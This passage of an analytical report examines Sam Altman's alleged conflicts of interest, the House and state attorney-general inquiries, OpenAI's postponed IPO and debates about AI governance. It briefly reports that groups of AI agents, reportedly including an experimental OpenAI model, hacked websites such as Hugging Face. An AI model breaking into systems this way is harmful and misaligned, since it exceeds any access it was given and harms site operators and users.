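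Helion raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). The round had grown to $500 million by September, despite uncertainty over whether Helion would meet its schedule for supplying Microsoft (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). If Altman kept all his shares, they were worth more than $4.5 billion at the June price, nearly three times their value at the end of 2025.

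The June price is also the best available evidence on whether $35 billion was reasonable. Investors paid less than half that price a few months later, which suggests that OpenAI would have overpaid. The comparison is imperfect because Helion by then had to raise money without OpenAI. The Journal also expected Thrive Capital, a firm close to Altman, to lead the new round, so some of the investors may have known him.

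### What recusal and an audit committee can prevent

Altman's main answer is that he recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He also testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. When the two companies signed their first agreement in 2024, he recused himself on both sides and did not sign it.

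An executive who recuses himself in this way cannot approve his own deal, but he can still propose and recommend it, and the employees who assess it know what their chief executive wants. Altman said that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. For years he did so while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy to OpenAI, and recusing himself from individual votes could not separate those two roles.

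Altman was more closely involved in OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024. His Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public that year, and he had sold them by the end of 2025. He told the court that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". The board may have had good reasons to involve him, but most people would not say that someone who takes part in a negotiation is recused from it.

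An audit committee of independent directors can require an executive to list his holdings, order an independent valuation, compare other suppliers and refuse a deal. American company law generally allows deals in which an executive has an interest if informed directors without such an interest approve them. After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board set up an audit committee and tightened its policies on conflicts of interest, but it never published the details. OpenAI turned down the Helion investment, which suggests that someone could refuse Altman, but nobody outside the company knows whether the reason was the committee, the doubtful employees or a shortage of money.

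Altman's approach to SoftBank would have been harder for such a committee to police, because OpenAI's board does not vote on what SoftBank buys. He asked the Japanese investment group to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. Son may simply have liked Helion, but an investor who wants good relations with OpenAI has a reason to do its chief executive a favour.

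### What Comer asked for

Comer's letter, which the House Oversight Committee (2026) published, describes an inquiry into whether money from nonprofits is invested in start-ups to inflate their valuations. Comer asked OpenAI to provide by 22 May a briefing from its chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer with oversight of the audit committee, along with all documents since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

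The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* wrongly reported that the committee had demanded testimony from Altman himself. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* described the request correctly. Comer addressed the letter to Altman but asked for a briefing by someone else, and he did not issue a subpoena. He also did not directly ask for a list of Altman's investments or for the papers on the Helion proposal, although some of those papers would probably mention the audit committee.

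Of the letter's nine footnotes, five cite the Journal's report of 16 April, two a Reuters story about the trial, one Altman's Forbes profile and one the House's rules. Comer's inquiry came after Farrow and Marantz's article in The New Yorker, but his letter does not mention the magazine and visibly draws on other reporting. Tech Brew wrote that allegations discussed in the trial had prompted the inquiry, which is only partly right, since the Helion figures came from the Journal.

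Comer cited the Journal's findings about the proposed $500 million investment and the employees' unease, but left out its findings that OpenAI refused to invest and that Altman recused himself from the formal decision. He also wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down because of "the little they knew" about his investments. That was a reason for some directors, but Helen Toner testified that there was no single cause.

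His focus on nonprofits does not fit OpenAI perfectly either, because most of OpenAI's money comes from investors who expect a return, not from donors. But a bad deal would still have hurt the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. It owns 26% of the company, so it would have borne about $130 million of a $500 million loss.

Reuters reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman steps aside from a decision and Brockman takes over, Brockman may have some of the same financial interests.

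### What the attorneys general asked the SEC to do

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led the 12 May letter to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The first reports, including The Decoder's, listed six signatories, from Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The final letter had ten, with Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma added.

The attorneys general based their interest in OpenAI on public pensions, arguing that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Many pension funds invest in index funds, which hold every company in a stock index in proportion to its size. Once an index includes OpenAI, the index funds that track it have to buy OpenAI's shares, whatever their managers think of Altman. Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026)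 reported that Knudsen was worried about the pensions of teachers and police officers.

"Forced" is a little strong, since a state chooses to use index funds and could ask for one that excludes a particular company. The argument also applies to any very large IPO. About a week earlier, SOC Investment Group had asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings because of concerns about the reliability of its financial figures.

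The attorneys general also wrote that full transparency would let investors, including state funds, decide whether to buy OpenAI's shares. Index funds that must buy the shares cannot make that decision, but disclosure can still protect them indirectly. Other investors will pay less for a company with serious conflicts of interest, so the index funds will pay less too. Disclosure also gives shareholders grounds to sue if the company's statements prove false.

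Columbia Gorge News listed four disclosures that the attorneys general want in OpenAI's filings:

- Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company he had invested in, and how the board reviewed it
- the circumstances of his removal in 2023, including any findings about his candour and undisclosed investments, and what OpenAI has done about them since
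- the arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the IPO

Parts of this list go beyond normal practice. SEC rules already require a public company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and to describe how it reviews them. The Helion power agreement could well fall under those rules, but a rejected proposal normally would not, so investors might never read about the proposed $500 million investment in a filing. The request about 2023 is also difficult to meet because WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal, delivered its findings orally.

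The attorneys general also wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist", according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. They are asking for more than a review of IPO documents can deliver. In such a review, the SEC checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. It does not decide whether the company is a good investment, and it cannot order a chief executive to sell his shares in other businesses.

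Published accounts of the letter, including West Virginia's, do not mention The New Yorker. The Journal had reported on the Helion proposal almost four weeks earlier and is the more likely source of the self-dealing charge. The question about Altman's candour overlaps with the subject of Farrow and Marantz's article, but the old board had raised it publicly in 2023, so the attorneys general could have asked it without reading the article.

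### The defence

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified under oath in court on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor knows what Altman has told the present board, but he joined only after the dismissal, so he cannot say from his own experience whether Altman was equally open with the directors who removed him.

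Taylor has a personal interest in defending Altman, because as chairman he is responsible for managing Altman's conflicts of interest, and an admission that Altman had hidden something would reflect badly on him. But the Journal also reported that some shareholders had privately suggested Taylor as Altman's successor, which would give him a reason to judge Altman more harshly if he wanted the job.

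The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he recused himself when appropriate. He and Knudsen may partly be referring to different kinds of disclosure. Knudsen accused him of "undisclosed conflicts of interest", while Altman and Taylor were describing what the board knew. Altman could have told the board everything but the public very little, which is generally allowed at a private company but not at a listed one.

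OpenAI said less in public than its witnesses did in court. It did not immediately respond to questions from the Los Angeles Times about Comer's letter or from Bloomberg Law about the attorneys general. Taylor had told the Journal that he saw every day why Altman was "uniquely qualified" to lead the company, but that statement does not address the conflicts. Helion told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so the companies could explore partnerships.

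Critics called the inquiries partisan. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* complained that Republicans were investigating Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Comer and all ten attorneys general are Republicans, and Musk, who was suing Altman at the time, had worked for the Trump administration. But inconsistency among Republicans would not reduce Altman's interest in Helion, and the Journal had documented the proposal before any of them wrote a letter.

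Not all Republicans have been hostile to his investments either. In May a Republican committee chairman asked whether Altman was using OpenAI to raise Helion's value. In October the Trump administration was planning to put $175 million into Helion, the Commerce Department's largest commitment so far to a single fusion company, according to Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*. Stenlund added that Helion's backers include people with ties to Trump.

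### What came of the inquiries by December 2026

Neither inquiry had produced a public result by early December 2026. The House committee does not appear to have announced a hearing, a report or a subpoena on Altman's investments. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI gave the briefing or handed over the documents. OpenAI may have answered privately, as companies often do with such requests, or the committee may have lost interest.

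The SEC declined to comment to Reuters on the attorneys general's letter. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed documents for its IPO with the SEC in June, but the filing is confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it contains the disclosures the states wanted or whether the SEC has pressed OpenAI for them.

State attorneys general moved on to other complaints about OpenAI. In June several states opened an investigation into possible harm to users. In August the Iowa Attorney General's Office led a group of states that demanded an end to the tests behind the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company. Eight of the ten signatories of the May letter took part. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena over the hacking, which involved an experimental OpenAI model, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and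 Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama had also signed the May letter about Altman's investments, but on that subject it had only asked the SEC to act.

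## OpenAI's planned stock-market listing

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from private investors at a valuation of $852 billion. It was preparing an IPO that might value it at more than $1 trillion. The article therefore mattered financially as well as morally, because doubts about Altman might lower that price or delay the IPO. By December OpenAI had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 and was struggling to complete a much smaller private round. But nobody involved has publicly blamed the article or Altman's reputation, and OpenAI's losses, its confusing revenue figures and a weak market could explain both problems on their own.

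### Sarah Friar's doubts about the timetable

On Sunday 5 April, the day before The New Yorker's article appeared, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, disagreed with Altman over when to list the company. The report, as quoted by the technology critic Ed Zitron, said Friar had told colleagues that she did not believe OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2026. She thought too much procedural and organisational work remained, and she was not sure revenue would grow fast enough to support the company's spending commitments.

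Altman wanted to take OpenAI public as early as the fourth quarter of 2026 and to spend $600 billion over five years, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift*. That averages $120 billion a year, more than three times the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI later told investors to expect for 2026. A finance chief would have reason to worry about those numbers no matter who was chief executive.

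Altman had also left Friar out of some financial discussions, including a meeting with a major investor about buying servers. Fortune (2026) quoted The Information's remark that "her absence was notable and awkward", because she had taken part in an earlier conversation on the same subject. Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo rather than Altman. Simo had just announced she was taking medical leave, so Friar's manager would be away while the company prepared one of the largest share sales in history.

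This dispute was about timing and spending, and it does not show that Altman lied to anyone. But it resembles one of the complaints in the article, because the former directors also said Altman had not told them about matters they were supposed to oversee.

The Information discussed the two stories together in its newsletter and doubted that Altman and Friar could credibly pitch an IPO to investors. It considered Friar more vulnerable, but added that the article might suggest OpenAI would be better off if Altman left. Both were still in their jobs in August.

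### How a chief executive's reputation can affect a listing

An S-1 must describe the main risks of buying a company's shares. OpenAI's will almost certainly mention Altman, because companies routinely warn investors that losing a key executive would hurt the business, as Tesla has long done with Elon Musk. But this standard warning doesn't address what might happen if Altman stays, which is what worries people who distrust him.

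The S-1 also creates legal liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the document contains an important false statement or omits a fact it needed to include. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, but its directors, the banks selling the shares and the executives who signed the document can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully.

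The chief executive and the chief financial officer must both sign the registration statement. Friar could therefore be held personally liable if OpenAI listed before its accounts and controls were ready, so she had good reason to be cautious whatever she thought of Altman. She would also find it harder to show that she had investigated carefully if she had missed meetings about some of the company's largest purchases.

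Much of the article concerns assurances that Altman allegedly gave in private and later denied or contradicted. A chief executive who tells two partners incompatible things causes an argument in a private company, but doing the same in an offering document can lead to a lawsuit by thousands of shareholders. OpenAI must also decide how much to say in its S-1 about Altman's 2023 dismissal. If it explains in detail why the directors removed him, it will draw every potential buyer's attention to the charge of dishonesty. If it says little, shareholders who later lose money may argue that it hid something important.

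Doubts about a chief executive can also reduce what investors will pay. In a simple textbook model, a company is worth its expected cash flow for the next year divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. If they demand a return of 10% and expect growth of 6%, they will pay 25 times the cash flow. If distrust makes them demand 10.5%, they will pay about 22 times, or 11% less. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of about $111 billion. The model fits OpenAI badly because the company is losing money, but it shows how even mild doubt could greatly reduce a company's value. Investors who distrust management may also assume that its forecasts are too high.

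OpenAI's dependence on Altman makes this harder to fix. His removal in 2023 nearly emptied the company, so a board that lost confidence in him again might hesitate to act, and investors know that. OpenAI has become somewhat less dependent on him since. By late August 2026, Greg Brockman was running daily operations after Simo and other senior executives left, while Altman remained chief executive, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That may reassure investors who worry about Altman's management, but it does less for those worried about conflicts of interest, because Brockman shares some of Altman's investments.

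### Whether investors had already priced in Altman

Dave Lee made the fullest argument that the article mattered to the IPO, in the Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. He wrote on 9 April that Altman was one of the biggest risks facing OpenAI, even though the IPO documents were unlikely to list him as one. Investors already had to ask whether AGI was possible and whether the company could pay for it. Lee thought they now also had to worry about a chief executive who was "highly unpredictable and prone to falsehoods", and that this uncertainty would reduce the company's value.

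Lee also connected Altman's character to his business decisions. Altman says he avoids conflict, and Lee suspected this makes him unable to turn ideas down. OpenAI had closed its video app Sora, its data-centre project Stargate had run into trouble, and the device it was developing with the former Apple designer Jony Ive had yet to appear. Google was taking market share from ChatGPT, and programmers preferred Anthropic's coding tool to OpenAI's. Lee contrasted Altman with Steve Jobs, who shut down Apple projects that did not fit his plan.

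Lee's first argument is stronger than his second. Investors have to rely on what a chief executive tells them, particularly when they cannot yet see the company's accounts. The list of setbacks shows that OpenAI tried too many things, but few of these problems have much to do with honesty. Google could have taken users from ChatGPT under any management, and dropping a failing video app shows some discipline. Lee himself acknowledged that The New Yorker had not identified a scandal.

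Altman's treatment of investors is more relevant. Lee recalled that the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how OpenAI could afford its spending commitments on its current revenue. Altman replied, "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer." A chief executive can dismiss that question while investors are competing for shares, but the shareholders of a listed company will ask it every three months.

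Kahn (2026) had raised the subject two days before Lee in his Fortune column, *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?* The title describes the company as the problem, not only Altman. That description also covers the trouble with Friar and the changes among senior executives, which could put off even an investor who trusted Altman completely.

The opposing view is that investors already knew about Altman's reputation and bought anyway. The old board's statement, Helen Toner's accusations and the reporting of Karen Hao and Keach Hagey were all public before investors put $122 billion into OpenAI. If investors had already accounted for the charge of dishonesty, an article repeating it should not have changed the price much.

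Gene Munster, managing partner of Deepwater Asset Management, which owns a stake in OpenAI, was similarly relaxed about a different unfavorable report. On 27 April the Wall Street Journal described slowing user growth, missed revenue goals and Friar's private concern that OpenAI was not ready for the disclosure standards of a public company. In *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026), he said the report was true but that people were "over-analyzing" it. He said that OpenAI was still growing quickly, that its computing contracts depended on its growth rate, and that it was unclear whether the company had missed its real forecasts or more ambitious internal targets. He was "not concerned" about his firm's stake. Munster had an interest in saying so, and he was discussing growth rather than Altman's honesty, but his clients' money was also at risk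 if he was wrong.

Investors' behaviour in September is better evidence. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors approached OpenAI and offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. The offer was about 40% above the March valuation and came five months after the article and four months after the Musk trial. People who believed that Altman's character made the company uninvestable would not have made this offer.

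The article may still have had an effect. Investors had known the general charge, but not the contents of Sutskever's memos or Amodei's notes, and some of Altman's backers in 2023 told Farrow that such details would have worried them more. The valuation might also have risen further without the article. And early offers do not always lead to completed purchases, as OpenAI learned that autumn.

### From the confidential filing to "not 2026"

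On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). The company said it had not decided when to list. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) reported that by 10 June Altman had told employees to expect an IPO within a year, which allowed for any date up to June 2027. OpenAI appears never to have publicly promised a 2026 listing, so the later "delay" was a change from press reports of its plans.

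Days after the filing, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. The subpoenas gave the company's lawyers another risk to describe.

On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, one of the main considerations was the IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. SpaceX had raised $85 billion that month, and its valuation jumped to $1.8 trillion before its shares fell sharply. Share prices around the world were also swinging.

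Another reason was specific to OpenAI. Altman had reportedly rejected an earlier listing at a lower valuation and was holding out for $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In theory, doubts about Altman could have helped keep the valuation for a 2026 listing below that. But OpenAI had not yet met with investors about the IPO, so none of them had formally had the chance to turn it down, and the accounts of the June reports don't mention the article or his honesty as a reason for waiting.

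In August Friar gave staff a firmer date, telling an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March let the company choose when to list. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed, and that some were nervous about the number of executives who had left. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time, while OpenAI's losses had widened.

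The final timetable matched what Friar had wanted in April, and Friar, whom The Information had described as likely to be replaced, announced it to staff. She may have persuaded Altman, or market conditions may have changed his mind, since SpaceX shares had fallen sharply and he did not have the trillion-dollar valuation he wanted. Either could have happened without The New Yorker's article.

Altman himself ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September, but for a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said OpenAI had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how AI companies and governments could cooperate, and that he was happy to delay the IPO for this. He also said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

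He could point to real events. Groups of AI agents had broken into websites such as Hugging Face. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development. A company that may have to pause its most profitable work has a sensible reason not to go public just beforehand, because new shareholders would expect growth and might sue if it stopped.

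But safety cannot be the original reason for the delay. The New York Times had reported in June that the listing would probably move to 2027, and Friar had told staff about it in August, before most of that month's alarm. Safety could have made a likely delay definite. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) accepted that the fears about safety were valid but wondered whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. The suspicion is reasonable, since a delay for safety sounds more responsible than a delay to get a better price. Outsiders also have to take Altman's answer largely on trust, because only people inside OpenAI know how much weight safety had in the decision.

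Within days of the interview, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and the New York Times reported the talks about a private round. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the extra money could let OpenAI put off its listing by one or two quarters. A private round is compatible with Altman's safety argument, since a company can delay an IPO and still need cash. But private investors also expect a return, and a pause in development would hurt them too.

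### The revenue correction and the smaller private round

In late September the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but on 8 October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. Annualised revenue is the sales of a short period, such as a month, projected over a year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) attributes the gap to an accounting difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors had wanted to compare the two companies.

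Both methods comply with American accounting rules, so on this account OpenAI did not invent any sales. Lee had warned in an April footnote that the companies count revenue differently and that their S-1s would allow the first true comparison. But investors still felt misled, or at least confused. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, citing the Financial Times, described a gap of $20 billion between the real figure and what investors "had been led to believe". AI shares fell after the news, according to Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026).

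This was the part of OpenAI's fundraising closest to the article's subject, because it concerned whether people could rely on what the company told them. The published accounts do not say who at OpenAI chose the $70 billion figure or how clearly the company labelled it, and they do not connect it to Altman. The sources who gave the accounting explanation said the investors had asked for the comparison. That explanation is more ordinary than what a reader of the article might suspect, which is the familiar complaint that different people were given different versions.

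In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its private round at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported on 31 October that the target was down to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November.

Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion the market had first expected. This hurt OpenAI by giving investors another large AI company to buy and by making OpenAI's own price harder to justify. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times, as quoted in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026).

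According to reports on 1 December, OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to commit, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The Financial Times had spoken to six people familiar with the fundraising. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that one adviser said no wealthy clients wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved.

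The investors worried mainly about OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, nearly 24 times Anthropic's $567 million. The Information reported that OpenAI could use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Investors also feared that Democrats would regulate AI more strictly after their victory in the midterm elections.

Some of the complaints were about candour. Investors found OpenAI's finances opaque and its annualised figures ambiguous, and critics questioned how reliable its non-binding spending commitments were. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* that some backers were irritated that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. A chief executive is responsible for how the company communicates, but in the published accounts of the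 Financial Times report, no investor mentions the article, the 2023 dismissal or Altman's honesty.

OpenAI responded that its annualised revenue had risen by more than 70% in the third quarter and that its revenue from businesses had doubled. It had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and expected revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. A valuation of $1.25 trillion was about 12 times that forecast, which investors who believed it would have found fairly cheap. Investors' reluctance suggests that many did not believe the forecast, or thought the growth would cost too much.

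### What would show that the article had an effect

Even the reduced valuation was 47% higher than the one in March, so the article did not cause a collapse. A smaller effect is harder to rule out. The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion was about 11%, the same drop that the textbook model gives when the required return rises by half a percentage point. That match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but a slight loss of trust and a slightly worse market can lower a price by the same amount, so the price alone is not enough to tell which was responsible.

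For a listed company, an economist would estimate the article's effect by comparing the share price just before and after publication with the prices of similar companies. OpenAI has no public share price, but a rough substitute is SoftBank, which stock-market investors regard as its largest outside investor. SoftBank's shares fell nearly 10% after the Wall Street Journal reported the missed revenue goals in April, and as much as 13% in June on news that the IPO might be delayed. Coverage of the listing mentions no comparable fall after the article. Even if SoftBank's shares had fallen on 6 April, nobody could have separated the article's effect from that of The Information's report on Friar's doubts the day before.

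In April, private share sales valued OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $850 billion each. By November, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO, while OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and having difficulty getting it. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in revenue and lost far less money, so investors would probably have preferred it whoever ran the two companies. Trust in Altman would be a plausible explanation only for a gap that remained after accounting for sales, growth and losses, and even that gap could have other causes, such as the companies' different products.

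Investors' documents would be more convincing evidence of the article's effect than prices. Large investors write memos explaining why they buy or decline, and a memo that cited the article as a reason to pay less would be direct evidence. So would a demand for particular terms, such as a plan for replacing Altman, a new independent director or stricter rules on his outside investments. A future shareholder lawsuit could make these documents public, as Musk's lawsuit did with many of OpenAI's private messages.

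The listing will also produce evidence. OpenAI must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so anyone can then read what the company says about Altman, his investments and the events of 2023. After a review, the SEC normally publishes its correspondence with the company. Those letters would show whether SEC staff asked about Altman's candour and whether OpenAI changed its answer. The attorneys general's letter might still have prompted such a question more than The New Yorker did, unless the question concerned something that only Farrow and Marantz had reported, such as the unwritten findings of the WilmerHale review.

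## Whether AI governance should depend on a chief executive's honesty

Musk's lawyers, the attorneys general and OpenAI's investors all had reasons to ask whether Altman tells the truth, but how much AI governance should depend on the answer is a separate question. Some critics think honesty matters more in the head of an AI company than in other executives, while Altman's defenders reply that he is much like other successful founders. Others would not trust any individual with decisions this important. Altman has often said that boards and democratic governments should be able to overrule him.

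### Why character might matter more at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders gave its directors the power to dismiss a chief executive they did not trust with the mission, even if that hurt the business. Altman raised money and hired researchers on those terms, so he has little reason to object when people hold him to them.

OpenAI has since acquired ordinary shareholders, which weakens this argument for most business decisions, but it still applies to safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists commitments that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, obtained from OpenAI. One requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security.

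Outsiders also cannot check most safety decisions. A ChatGPT user can judge whether an answer is useful, but cannot tell whether OpenAI skipped a test before releasing the model or how an unreleased model behaved. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the company's word, which at OpenAI often means Altman's.

Patients cannot check a new drug themselves, so regulators demand trial results and inspect factories rather than rely on drug executives to be unusually honest. AI companies face fewer such checks, so their executives' character matters more, though it would matter less if governments added checks.

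A chief executive's honesty would still matter somewhat under independent review, because reviewers often start with what the company gives them. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 50 of a company's releases is dangerous and that independent testers catch nine out of ten of these before release. About one release in 500 then does harm. If the testers see only the results the company selects, a dishonest company can push that rate back towards one in 50, so reviewers need evidence of their own.

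### Graham's comparison with other founders

Paul Graham defended Altman by saying he is no less honest than Musk. He also wrote, as The Ringer reported, that Altman is "not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley. Graham has admired Altman's drive since at least 2008, when he wrote that if someone parachuted Altman onto an island full of cannibals and came back five years later, Altman would be king.

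There is some evidence that investors do well when they leave forceful founders in charge. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on companies with more than one class of shares, a structure that usually gives founders most of the votes. Since 1980, technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class of shares have trailed by 2.4 points.

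This does not prove that founder control causes success, because investors are most willing to give up votes when a company already looks promising. Share prices also do not measure honesty, or harm to people who never bought the shares. The research applies poorly to Altman because he has no special voting shares, and his power comes instead from the loyalty of employees and investors, as the board found in 2023.

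Graham may still be right that Altman is typical. Nobody has published a comparable 18-month investigation of his main rivals, so readers cannot tell whether they would look better under the same scrutiny. If he is typical, that is a reason to be fair to him, but not to trust him. Replacing him would then solve little, because the next chief executive would probably come from the same group of powerful people. Anyone who accepts Graham's comparison and believes Altman's former colleagues therefore has good reason to want checks on everyone in that group.

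### The case for outside review

Marcus had argued for outside review in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* before the article appeared. Casey Newton reached a similar conclusion in Platformer. He wrote that AI companies ask the public to trust them with a technology that "everyone involved believes could end in disaster", so they should at least "let the rest of us have a vote".

Neither argument requires Altman to be a liar. An honest chief executive can be too optimistic, misread a test or give in to pressure from competitors. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a company that holds back a model loses customers to rivals, and that the companies furthest behind have the most to gain from taking risks. Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to let any private company decide whether its own models are safe enough.

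Government reviewers usually know less about a model than the people who built it, and they may be slow. A government that can block models could use that power to reward friendly companies or punish critics. Altman's warning about the "ring of power" applies to officials too, if the same few people control both the technology and its regulation.

These are good reasons to divide the power among several institutions, publish the reviewers' findings and let companies appeal to a court. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision to the company, which has the best information but also the most to gain from a release.

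### What Altman has said about constraints on himself

In June 2023, Altman told a Bloomberg conference that people should not trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him. Five months later the board fired him, but he was back within days. Musk's lawyers showed the jury a clip from an early 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board could legally fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work". Altman called this a governance failure of its own kind.

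Altman can believe that a board should have the power to dismiss him and still object to how it used that power. But when he describes a governance failure, he leaves out his own part in making the dismissal fail. In court he also called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", which is a strange way to describe directors using a power he had said they should have.

Altman's support for democratic control has a similar history. In April 2026 he wrote that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. Newton agreed but objected that OpenAI had fought legislatures "at every turn". That fairly summarised OpenAI's record on the bills Newton listed, but it describes the company's later lobbying less accurately, because in June OpenAI asked Congress for binding safety rules modelled on state laws.

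Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as a reason to keep building AI, but also as a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes", and offered their ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards. A limit on capability would constrain OpenAI more than anything in its April policy proposal. Someone would have to measure how capable a model is and stop a company that exceeded the limit, and a company cannot credibly do both for itself.

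### The board and the OpenAI Foundation

The directors of the for-profit company can dismiss Altman, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints those directors. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's power to appoint them comes from a special class of stock called Class N, not from its 26% stake. The Foundation therefore keeps this power even if an IPO reduces its percentage of the company, and only its own board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

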